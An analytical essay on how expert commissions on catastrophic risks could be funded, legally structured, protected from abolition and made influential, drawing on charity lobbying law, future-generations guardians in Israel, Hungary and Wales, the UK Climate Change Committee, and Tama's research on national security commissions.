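Some people who want governments to reduce catastrophic risks think a global panel of experts could make this harder. The IPCC developed in the 1990s, when many governments were keen to cooperate, yet it had little effect on the course of emissions. Rivalry between the great powers has since increased, and many voters resent international institutions, so a politician who says that a UN panel recommends a measure may create opposition to it. The critics would prefer each country to make the case to its own citizens in its own terms. They worry most about measures that need broad political support, such as limits on AI development.

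Supporters of a panel reply that the IPCC was a target of polarisation and did not cause it. They argue that climate policy would have divided people anyway because it threatens large industries. They also point out that many opponents of climate policy now take care to accept the IPCC's basic findings, and argue instead about costs or whether other countries will do their share. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, was founded in 2012, when politics was already more divided, and nobody seems to have accused it of polarising its subject. Critics answer that biodiversity is not a national political issue in the United States, so there was little to polarise.

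The IPBES example is weak, but so is the claim that a panel would do harm. Neither side can compare the history of climate politics with one in which the IPCC never existed. The American vote against the UN's AI panel shows that such bodies can attract hostility from the start, although only one other country joined it. The danger seems greatest in countries where trust in scientists already follows party lines. Thürmer and colleagues cite one American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. They also cite a survey conducted before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies in support of research, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' attitudes got worse.

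A country can have its own assessment alongside the global one, as the United States has done with its National Climate Assessment. That gives politicians a domestic report to cite, but a government can still disrupt the work, as the American government did in April 2025 when it dismissed the scientists writing the next edition. A global panel could at least avoid making matters worse by letting national academies present its findings. The Brazilian experiment took a similar precaution by having a local instructor lead the sessions with no foreign researchers in the room.

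### What the law allows

An American charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office, so it could not follow *Nature*'s example. It may lobby, but by default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. That rule is vague, but most charities can instead choose a sliding scale under section 4911 of the US tax code, which bases the permitted amount on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes. If the illustrative commission were an American charity and spent its full $10 million on those purposes, it could spend $650,000 a year on lobbying.

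| Part of the spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| **Total: $10 million** | | **$650,000** |

Only a quarter of the $650,000 allowance, or $162,500, could go on urging the public to contact legislators. The total allowance reaches its cap of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than 50% on average over four years.

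Much of a commission's work would not count as lobbying. The lobbying rules cover attempts to influence specific legislation, so they usually don't apply to advice given to a regulator about its own regulations. Nonpartisan analysis is also exempt, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and doesn't directly urge them to contact legislators. A charity can also give technical advice when a legislative committee asks for it in writing. A report recommending DNA screening would normally not count as lobbying, but sending it to senators with a note asking them to vote for a screening bill would.

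A commission's sources of money also limit its lobbying. Recipients of federal grants can't charge lobbying to those grants, although they may lobby with other money if they keep the accounts separate. American private foundations can't earmark gifts for lobbying either, but a charity may generally use their unrestricted gifts for it. The illustrative commission therefore couldn't lobby with the third of its budget that comes from governments, and might not be able to use the third that comes from foundations. If the foundations tied all their grants to particular projects, companies would end up paying for the lobbying. AI companies could then be funding the commission's lobbying for an AI safety bill, which would be legal but hard to defend.

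The commission's supporters could instead set up a separate "social welfare" organisation, which American law allows to lobby without a fixed limit. Its donors can't deduct their gifts as charitable donations, and it can't receive federal grants if it lobbies.

England and Wales have no such scale. Under the Charity Commission's guidance on campaigning and political activity, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purposes. But it can't exist for a political purpose or make political activity the only thing it continues to do, and it must never support a party or candidate. It may agree with a party's policy as long as it keeps its independence. This leaves more to the trustees' judgement, so a commission there would need to record why it thought each campaign would help. A UN panel wouldn't be subject to national charity law, but the governments that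 created it might impose stricter limits, as they did when they told the AI panel not to prescribe policy.

### Four arrangements

A commission with money from all three groups of funders could organise its advocacy in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Closest example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy | HEI | Later findings are easier to trust | Officials may not see what to do |
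| Recommendations only | Bressler and Alstott's proposed panel | Officials receive specific proposals | Later findings may look like a defence of them |
| A separate campaigning organisation | Global Shield | Campaigners can lobby without speaking for the scientists | The public may not believe the two are separate |
| A campaign after the report | 9/11 Commission | Members can promote their own advice | A permanent body never reaches this point |

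Global Shield is an international group that presses governments to prepare for global catastrophes. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes how a $550,000 grant from the organisation's fund and members helped launch Global Shield. In September 2024, Global Shield brought members of Congress and officials together to discuss how to carry out an American law on managing catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation, then published an assessment of those risks, and the Department of Homeland Security based its report to Congress on it. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a review of the government's plans for continuing to function in an emergency.

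This division of labour is sensible because RAND could assess the risks while another organisation asked legislators to act. But the account comes from a funder with an interest in showing results, and it doesn't establish what Congress would have done without the group. Shared donors could also undermine the separation between research and campaigning. The same fund arranged a $429,000 grant for a forum at the National Academies on dialogue between the great powers. That isn't improper, but a commission's critics would quickly notice if one foundation paid for both its findings and the campaign based on them.

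A permanent commission would probably do best to make recommendations and leave lobbying to others. HEI's practice of making no policy recommendations suits a body whose regulator is already waiting for its results. Most catastrophic risks have no such regulator, and the experiments suggest that ordinary recommendations reduce trust only slightly. The commission could limit this loss further by making its advice conditional. It might say that if a government wants to prevent the most deaths for a given sum, DNA screening is a better choice than a larger vaccine stockpile. Officials could then reject the aim without having to dispute the science.

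A separate campaigning organisation, preferably with its own board, staff and donors, could take up the recommendations. The commission should answer that organisation's questions as it would anyone else's, and publicly correct its exaggerations. Members who want to campaign could do so under their own names after their terms end. This would give a permanent commission some of the benefit of the 9/11 Commission members' campaign, although former members would have to make clear that they no longer spoke for the commission.

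HEI's worry about later findings would remain, but the commission could partly address it by stating, when it first makes a recommendation, what evidence would change its mind. For example, it could promise to reconsider its advice on screening if suppliers missed more than a fifth of the dangerous orders in a test. If suppliers missed a third in a later test, everyone could check whether the commission kept its promise.

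## Legal form, powers and why some bodies are abolished

A commission that makes recommendations will eventually annoy a government. The commission's legal form largely determines how easily that government can abolish it.

| Legal form | Who can formally close it | What can stop its work without closure |
|---|---|---|
| Private charity | Its trustees or, in serious cases, a court | Donors stop giving |
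| Public body set up by a minister | The minister | The minister cuts its budget or appoints friendlier members |
| Parliamentary committee | Parliament, by changing its rules | The parties appoint members who take little interest |
| Body created by statute | The legislature, by changing the law | The legislature withholds money, or nobody fills the vacant posts |
| Subsidiary organ of the UN General Assembly | The Assembly, by resolution | Member states withhold money or cooperation |

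A charity is the hardest of these legal forms for ministers to close, but they have no duty to read its reports. A statute can require ministers to consider a body's reports, but the body then depends on the legislature. As Jones and colleagues point out, no British law is more fundamental than any other, so Parliament can repeal the statute. A UN organ is fairly safe from any single government. For example, the United States voted against the UN's AI panel but did not stop it.

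Governments have often used the methods in the last column, which attract less attention than a vote on abolition. The best evidence comes from the bodies that several countries set up to represent future generations.

### Israel's power to delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, held the post. He could comment on bills, propose laws and demand information from ministries and state companies, but his remit excluded defence and foreign affairs.

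The main power of the commissioner at the Knesset Commission for Future Generations was to delay bills, although Jones and colleagues call it an effective veto. Under the founding law, in the commission's unofficial translation, committee chairmen had to give the commissioner "reasonable time", at his discretion, to collect data and evaluate any bill he had declared relevant. The law set no maximum. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a set of fact sheets on such institutions, explains that this gave him the most leverage over urgent bills that affected the budget.

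Shoham knew that a commissioner who held up bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides", a remark quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). He therefore rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes. He once informally threatened government representatives with a delay in order to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

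With up to four staff and about €400,000 a year, Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. The average Knesset member proposed about ten bills in the same period and passed two or three, according to *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that includes interviews with senior officials from the Israeli and Welsh offices. The comparison may overstate the office's success, because its initiatives included amendments to existing laws.

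When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor, although the law required one. Formal abolition came later, in 2007 according to Kopča and in 2010 according to Rose and Hoffmann. The law had protected Shoham himself quite well, because the Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and needed a committee's agreement. But the law offered no remedy if the Speaker left the post empty, and a simple majority could amend it.

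The Knesset's research centre attributed the closure to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. The cost was small, so the second reason is more convincing. One member complained that the commission did not separate providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The former deputy commissioner told Kopča that some politicians also disliked the media attention Shoham received and questioned an unelected official's right to speak for future generations.

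### Hungary's enforcer

Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 with even stronger powers. He could investigate environmental complaints, enter sites where irreversible damage was imminent, take cases to court and suspend harmful administrative regulations pending a review of their legality. In his first 18 months, his office of about 35 people handled 422 complaints and launched 271 investigations.

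Fülöp also had better legal protection than Shoham. Parliament had passed the law almost unanimously, and removing him required a two-thirds majority. But Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. In 2011 it placed the ombudsman under a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and cut his powers and resources. Fülöp resigned in 2012. The office still exists, but its holder is now a deputy who can act only with the general commissioner's agreement.

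It is unclear whether Fülöp's powers provoked the government. He had made enemies, including a wealthy supporter of Orbán, but the same reform merged all four of Hungary's specialised commissioners into one office, and the other three did not deal with future generations. A government concentrating power might have done the same to a much weaker ombudsman.

### The bodies that lasted

Finland's Committee for the Future was set up in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, and it has four civil servants and a research budget of about €70,000 a year. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the future and the committee replies. The committee can't block anything, but it can propose resolutions that bind the government if the whole parliament passes them. Its reply tends to come late in the term, leaving the government little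 time to act on it.

Jones and colleagues think the committee has lasted partly because its members are politicians, which gives its findings political weight and means parliament has no outside body to resent. The disadvantage is that its members face the same elections that make other politicians short-sighted.

The Scottish Parliament set up Scotland's Futures Forum in 2005 as a separate company, and Singapore's government created its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 inside the Prime Minister's Office. The Forum organised more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, while the Centre trains civil servants to plan for several possible futures. Both can only research, advise and teach. Both were still running when Jones and colleagues first published their comparison in 2018, though Singapore's ruling party had not changed since the Centre was created.

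The Welsh commissioner, a post filled since 2016, has more power than any of these. A public body can reject the commissioner's recommendations if it has a good reason or prefers another course, but it must publish its reasons. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the power when they list the recommendations as binding. The government appoints the commissioner for seven years, controls the budget and can dismiss a commissioner who is unfit for the job.

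The deputy commissioner told Kopča that public bodies speak more honestly to an office that can't punish them. She was defending her own office's design, but the argument is plausible. The office reported that the government had carried out 59% of the recommendations in its first major report. However, Wales's Auditor General found that the law behind the office "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended" and that some public bodies had given the law little or no explicit thought.

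The office is still active and willing to criticise ministers, despite losing a fifth of its staff in April 2024. Before an announcement on the M4 motorway, the commissioner, Derek Walker, urged the government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has a section on AI. The commissioner has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*), though he has no power to impose one.

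### Does power provoke abolition?

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject institutions that receive too much power too early. Of their six cases, only the two with hard powers, Israel and Hungary, failed. If two of the six had failed at random, there would have been a 1 in 15 chance of it being those two. The pattern is suggestive, but six well-known examples are a poor sample, and a few more cases could easily change it.

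*Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) provides a better test. Rose looked for every independent guardian of future generations in a democracy, which excludes Finland's committee because its members are politicians. He found eight, excluding one that was designed to be temporary. He counted a guardian as strong if an act of parliament established it and it had at least one power that officials could not ignore.

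| Guardian | Period | Strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | Strong | Cut back |
| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | Strong | Closed |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | Strong | Active |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | Weak | Active |
| Canada's environment commissioner | Since 1996 | Weak | Active |
| Malta's guardian | Since 2012 | Weak | Active |
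| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Weak | Closed |
| France's council | 1993–1995 | Weak | Closed |

Two of the three strong guardians failed, compared with two of the five weak ones. There are 56 ways to pick three guardians from eight, and 28 of them include at least two of the four that failed. So even if strength made no difference, at least two of the four failures would be among the strong guardians half the time.

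The categories are also debatable. Rose scored each guardian's formal powers out of 21, and Hungary's "weak" deputy got 13, one more than the "strong" Welsh commissioner.

Rose instead suggests that guardians last longest with moderate powers, a firm basis in law and some mutual dependence with politicians. Hungary's ombudsman and Israel's commissioner had the highest scores, at 19 and 15, and France's council had the lowest, at 6. All three are gone, while most of those in between survive. Rose's explanation fits the eight cases better than the claim by Jones and colleagues, but he arrived at much of it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new cases.

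Politics may explain these closures better than design does. All four happened around the time of a change of government. The Israeli and Hungarian offices closed despite broad support at the start, and the Hungarian office's constitutional backing did not protect it once Orbán had the votes to replace the constitution. The French council's president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest at French nuclear tests, and nobody replaced him.

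Rose found little support for some philosophers' worry that a short-sighted democracy would never create a strong guardian. Israel and Hungary created the two strongest guardians when growth was low and unemployment was high, which should have made politicians less willing to think about the distant future.

### Survival is a poor measure of success

Malta's guardian has survived, but it causes politicians so little trouble that they have little reason to abolish it. All its members resigned in 2015 because they had too few resources to do their job, and it went without a regular committee until December 2016. Its budget is now €70,000 a year, and Rose and Hoffmann call it largely symbolic.

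A founder should care about a body's total influence over its lifetime. If a body changes *n* decisions a year and has a probability *q* of closing each year, it will change about *n* / *q* decisions on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forceful commission changes ten decisions a year and has a 20% annual chance of closure. On average, it will last about five years and change 50 decisions. A cautious commission that changes one decision a year and has a 4% annual chance of closure will last about 25 years on average and change only 25.

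This favours giving a commission more power than Jones and colleagues recommend, as long as the changes it makes outlast it. A law protecting a coastline can outlast the commission, but monitoring new viruses or AI systems can't, because somebody has to keep doing it. A dramatic closure may also discourage other countries from setting up a similar commission.

### Closing a body that can only advise

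The UK Sustainable Development Commission had about 60 staff and no power to make anyone follow its advice. It assessed government departments' plans and often disagreed with government policy. A new coalition took office in May 2010, announced within months that it would stop funding the commission, and closed it in 2011. The government said this was to save money. Jones and colleagues suspect that the commission's criticism also played a part, though they admit the motives are unclear.

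The commission had no founding statute, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament to repeal one. Welsh politicians noticed this and, after appointing one of the commission's former members as an interim commissioner, created the present office by law in 2015. Jones and colleagues quote an account of how people learned the "fragility of a purely administrative structure" from the closure.

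A body created by statute can still lose its budget. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw the office, and it produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to health care. It could not delay a bill or require an answer from anyone. Republicans won control of both houses in 1994 after promising to make government smaller, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed, although its founding law remains in force.

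The office therefore had most of the features that should protect an advisory body, including a statute, supervision by both parties and very little power. But few members of Congress would lose anything they needed immediately if it closed. Some also thought its reports took too long and favoured the Democrats. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of this work, which suggests that it was still needed.

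### Replacing the members

A government that wants to use a committee's authority can replace its members instead of abolishing it. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. Once the government adopts a recommendation, most private health insurers have to cover the vaccine without charge. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest, and began appointing replacements within days. Several of the replacements had publicly criticised vaccines.

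One reason to keep the committee was that its official advice could affect what millions of people paid for vaccines. The same advice in a private report from the new members would have changed little. When a body's advice has legal consequences, the power to appoint its members may therefore matter more than the power to abolish it.

The Vaccine Integrity Project, a privately funded group at the University of Minnesota, had started work in April 2025. After the dismissals, it reviewed the evidence on vaccines for doctors and medical societies, some of which issued their own recommendations. Donors and scientists can quickly replace the official committee's analysis, but not its legal effect, because federal insurance rules refer to that committee.

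Medical organisations also sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston provisionally suspended most of the new appointments, finding that they probably broke the law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced. The ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and the new committee had met and voted in the meantime. Courts can enforce membership rules, but too slowly to protect a committee's work during a crisis.

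### A duty to answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee may have the most useful kind of middle power. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created it to recommend limits on the country's emissions, called carbon budgets, and to report to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject its advice on a budget, but they must publish their reasons. They must also reply to each progress report. The committee can't delay a bill or punish anyone.

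Governments set the first six carbon budgets broadly in line with the committee's advice but have been slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In cases brought by campaign groups, the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's climate plans fell short of the Act's requirements. The Act places the duties on ministers and lets others enforce them, so the committee does not have to challenge the government itself.

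This arrangement also avoids a problem that Shoham faced, which was working out what future generations want. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, lists that difficulty among the reasons governments neglect them. The Climate Change Committee mostly doesn't have to decide what they want, because Parliament has already set a long-term target. It can concentrate on whether the government is likely to meet that target, which makes it harder for politicians to accuse the committee of imposing its own morality.

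A 2021 study that Averchenkova also co-wrote found that British members of Parliament used the committee's analysis in debates, both as a trusted source of information and to argue for stronger climate policy. This is evidence of influence on Parliament, but ministers may still not change what they do. Similar bodies can also face legal action themselves, as New Zealand's Climate Change Commission did in 2021 over an alleged error in its calculations, which Boyd and Wilson mention.

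Even a commission with moderate powers depends on political support. Only a handful of MPs voted against the UK's Climate Change Act in 2008, and a Conservative government strengthened its target in 2019. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Repeal could remove both the Climate Change Committee's legal basis and the target it monitors. By 2025 the committee had lasted seventeen years, much longer than Israel's commissioner, but that is a short time for a body that advises on 2050.

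### A legal form for the illustrative commission

The illustrative commission would do best as a charity, since no minister could then abolish it or dismiss its members. It would still need to be based in a country with independent courts, because governments can investigate a charity or threaten its tax exemption.

The commission could gain a right to government responses, like the Climate Change Committee's, without becoming a public body. A sympathetic parliament could pass a short law requiring the government to answer the commission's main reports within six months and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. If a later parliament repealed the law, the commission would lose that right in that country but could carry on elsewhere. Similar laws in several countries would make it less vulnerable to any one election. New Zealand's proposed commissioner for extreme risks would not have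 this protection, because the commissioner would be an officer of a single parliament.

Some parliaments might refuse to make their governments answer a private body that parliament can't control. In return, the commission could offer concessions such as an independent review every five years and a right for parliament to question its leaders in public. It should not ask for a power to delay legislation, because Shoham hardly dared to use his and a private body would have an even weaker claim to one.

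The commission's own rules should stagger members' terms and keep each member in office until a successor arrives, for up to a year. If no successor has been appointed by then, the remaining members should choose one. A similar rule in Israel would have forced the Knesset to vote openly on whether it still wanted a commissioner.

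## When expert advice changes policy

A commission can last for decades without changing what a government does. Governments ignored most of what the pandemic panels recommended before 2020, but Congress passed the 9/11 Commission's main proposal within months. Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has tried to explain such differences.

### Fifty-one American commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Tama uses the word "commission" for a temporary panel that Congress or the executive branch sets up. It must have at least two members, and not all of them can be government officials. It can only advise, and it must produce a final report within four years. He studied all 51 such commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006.

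He measured their influence by whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also used a score from one (no impact) to five (very large impact), based on interviews with 209 commissioners, staff members and officials. According to the reviews by Holsti and colleagues, the median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

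The book's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tests three conditions that should make a commission more influential:

- It responds to a crisis, which Tama defines as a disaster or a government scandal.
- The executive branch creates it, and not Congress.
- It has a narrow mandate.

The results supported all three. Tama explains that a crisis makes existing policy unpopular, so politicians look for an alternative they can agree on, and a unanimous report from respected members of both parties gives them one. He thinks this political credibility usually matters more than specialist knowledge. Executive commissions start work sooner and tend to be less divided, so they are more likely to finish while politicians still want reform. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and to promote their advice afterwards.

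*What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019), a memo for a new US commission on AI, gives adoption rates from a slightly larger set of 55 commissions.

| Main recommendations | Commissions formed after a crisis | Commissions formed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

*Recipe for Success* (2025), a guide for future commissions from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, also cites Tama's work. It puts the rate at about half for executive commissions formed after a crisis, against 31% for commissions formed without one. Even the lower figure is better than commissions' reputation would suggest. Tama notes the irony that crisis commissions, which politicians often appoint to take pressure off themselves, tend to bring more reform than commissions created to change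 policy.

### Adoption and cause

These adoption rates show what governments did after a commission reported, and they might have done some of it anyway. Suppose, with invented baselines, that after a disaster a government would have made 45% of the recommended changes without a commission. A commission with a 56% adoption rate would then be responsible for 11 percentage points. If a government facing no crisis would have made only 5% of the changes without a commission, one with a 31% adoption rate would be responsible for 26 points, so it would have had more than twice the influence despite its lower adoption rate.

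Executive commissions raise a similar problem, because officials may ask for advice they want to hear. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, sponsored the commission on the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he already favoured, according to one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues. Governments also choose which crises to investigate. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame, but don't appoint them when giving experts authority seems too risky. Governments may therefore appoint commissions in the crises where they are most willing to listen.

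Tama's best answer is his case studies. In 2004, President George W. Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission after American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Few people expected much from it. Its 74 proposals included a national security service inside the FBI, answerable on its budget to the new director of national intelligence, and a single national security division in the Justice Department. Tama found that the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the report. The FBI's director opposed the first proposal and Justice officials disagreed about the second, but Bush ordered both. A senior FBI official acknowledged the bureau's opposition but told Tama that the commission was the reason for the change. This account is more convincing than praise from the commission's own members because the official had no obvious reason to flatter it.

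His comparison of two commissions formed after al-Qaeda bombed American embassies in Africa in 1998 is weaker. The executive branch's commission led to important improvements in embassy security, while the one created by Congress led to no reform. But the first dealt with protecting embassies and the second with terrorism in general, so the different results could be due to their mandates rather than to who created them.

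The interview scores have problems too. The congressional commission scored 3.08, above the median, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, had worked for a 1990s commission on intelligence that scored only 2.78, and he credits it with many useful changes that outsiders would not have noticed. He may be biased, but he also points out that some scores rest on as few as two interviews, and the median number of interviews was six.

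Adoption is also a weak measure of success. Tama counts a commission as influential if the government adopts its proposals, even if they are badly carried out or do no good, because the commission has usually disbanded by then and can't control what happens next. That is fair to the commissioners, but a funder who wants fewer catastrophes needs to know whether the reforms worked. Congress created a director of national intelligence, for example, but gave the post less authority than the 9/11 Commission had proposed. Amy Zegart, who counted only recommendations that agencies had carried out, found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the decade before the 2001 attacks. Tama replies that those commissions mostly worked without a crisis, which helps explain why his results differ from hers. In the doctoral thesis *Fixing the national security state*, Kirchhoff adds that governments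 sometimes accept a commission's account of what went wrong and still reject its reforms.

### Scientists, statesmen and city officials

National security commissions mostly propose changes to how government is organised, a subject on which former senators and admirals can speak with authority. A commission on engineered viruses would have to persuade officials of facts they can't judge for themselves, so expertise may matter more there than Tama's results suggest.

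The Global Environmental Assessment project's research on scientific assessments of problems such as climate change supports this. It found that the most influential assessments were the ones many different audiences considered credible, salient and legitimate (the project's work includes Clark, Mitchell and colleagues' *Information as Influence*, 2002). Tama's conditions partly match these qualities, since a crisis makes a report salient and members from both parties make it legitimate. His conditions include no close equivalent of scientific credibility, perhaps because few of the commissions he studied depended on it.

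Haas (1992) explains in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, that governments turn to scientists when they can't work out the consequences of their choices, as with the first warnings about the ozone layer. Governments then need someone to explain how a process works and what would follow from each policy. Haas calls the networks that can do this "epistemic communities". Their members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a set of policies they want to apply. Their influence lasts when members gain positions in national ministries and international secretariats, because they can then act on their own advice.

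By this definition, asteroid researchers come close to being an epistemic community. They agree on how to find dangerous objects and largely on what to do about them. AI researchers don't come close, because they disagree about both what would cause a disaster and how likely one is. A commission's report can show governments which parts of the subject experts agree on, but it can't create a shared theory.

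Haas also describes limits on what experts can achieve. A study by G. John Ikenberry in the same issue found that economists planning the post-war economy could settle matters only in areas away from the main political fights, while much of the rest still depended on power.

International commissions of public figures have a mixed record. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, took part in six of them. In *Commission Diplomacy*, Evans (2013) lists more than 30 that reported between 1969 and 2009, and writes that some "have sunk utterly without trace". He distinguishes commissions that lead to specific action from those that change how people discuss a problem, and found fewer clear cases of the first kind than one might expect. The economist Jeffrey Sachs chaired two commissions that made many practical recommendations on development, but governments had taken up few of them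 when Evans wrote.

Evans's best example of both kinds of success is the Brundtland Commission, whose 1987 report popularised the idea of sustainable development and led to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. He also credits the commission with helping to establish the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But countries signed that treaty in September 1987, within months of the report, and negotiations had begun before the report came out, so it can hardly have been a major cause. Evans himself warns that a policy may match a recommendation without resulting from it.

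Commissions may matter most for their effect on ideas. Edward Luck, quoted in a book review in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, judges that international commissions have done more to change how people think about global issues than to change particular policies. Another contributor to the book doubts that popularising sustainable development fundamentally changed the world.

City governments provide a more exact test of whether good evidence leads to action. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with a group of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Most tested small changes to letters or emails, such as simpler wording. In 2021, the researchers asked the city departments whether they had used any of the tested versions since the trials.

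| Trials | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| No effect or a harmful one | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Introduced a new message | 6 of 52 | 12% |

The cities had helped run these trials and knew the results, yet they were almost as likely to adopt a change that had failed as one that had worked. They adopted changes with significant results about 5 percentage points more often than the others, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −15 to +26 points, so the sample is too small to rule out some effect of evidence. But experts surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had expected a much larger difference, predicting that cities would adopt 47% of the clearly successful changes and 11% of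 those that failed.

Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A department that sends a reminder every year can replace the old text, but someone has to remember, pay for and send a new letter. Cities got only about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting every change that worked.

The mechanism probably applies to a treaty on engineered viruses as well as to a letter about an unpaid bill, though the two are very different. It would be stronger for a treaty, which needs new staff, new money and often a new law.

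### A report that found its crisis

Five bodies with subjects closer to catastrophic risk show how far Tama's conditions apply. Only the Hart-Rudman Commission and the US commission on AI fit his definition. The other three were a standing international board, a private panel and a group working for a state governor.

| Body | Formed after a crisis? | Created by an executive? | Narrow mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
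| Hart-Rudman Commission | No | Yes, the Defense Department | No |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | Indirectly, after Ebola | No, WHO and the World Bank | Partly |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | No | No, private | Partly |
| National Security Commission on AI | No | No, Congress | No |
| California's frontier AI working group | No | Yes, the governor | Yes |

Former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman led a broad review of American security that began in the late 1990s. In their January 2001 report, they warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. Tama (2011) recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that the press barely covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. Bush and his vice-president declined to be briefed on it.

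The attacks of 11 September came eight months later. Journalists rediscovered the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002, a law created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined about 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

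The aide may be right about the department, but the attacks would surely have led to some reorganisation anyway. The commission probably shaped the form that reorganisation took, because legislators needed a plan quickly and the commission's had been ready since January.

Hart-Rudman is a more encouraging example for anyone planning a commission than the usual account of wasted foresight suggests. A report that fails on publication can still determine what happens later if a proposal is specific enough to become a bill and somebody in power remembers it. According to Tama's reply in Holsti and colleagues, Lieberman had taken no great interest in the idea before the attacks.

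### Two warnings about pandemics

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had even better timing than Hart-Rudman. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, it warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It called for seven actions by heads of government, donors and the UN, and set targets for September 2020. One target was for the UN to run at least two large exercises, including one on the deliberate release of a deadly respiratory pathogen.

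A year later, the board found little progress on any of the seven. That is a poor test of its influence, because no government could have rebuilt its health system in the four months before the pandemic, and officials were then occupied with the pandemic itself. But the crisis also created an opportunity like the one Hart-Rudman had benefited from. Governments launched an international Pandemic Fund in 2022, and WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025.

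Both broadly match what the board wanted. But several other panels, including the Independent Panel, had also called for more money and stronger international rules, and political leaders had taken up the idea of a treaty themselves. It is hard to find a decision that the board changed. Its first report mostly told governments to commit, invest and coordinate, so legislators had no distinctive plan to adopt. An international board also has no equivalent of a Senate committee that can turn its advice into law.

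The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense started in 2014 as a private American panel. Its leaders were former senator Joe Lieberman, whose bill had helped create the Department of Homeland Security, and Tom Ridge, the department's first secretary. Its 2015 blueprint made 33 recommendations for defending the country against biological attacks and outbreaks. One was to create a single national strategy, which Congress ordered in December 2016 and the White House published in September 2018.

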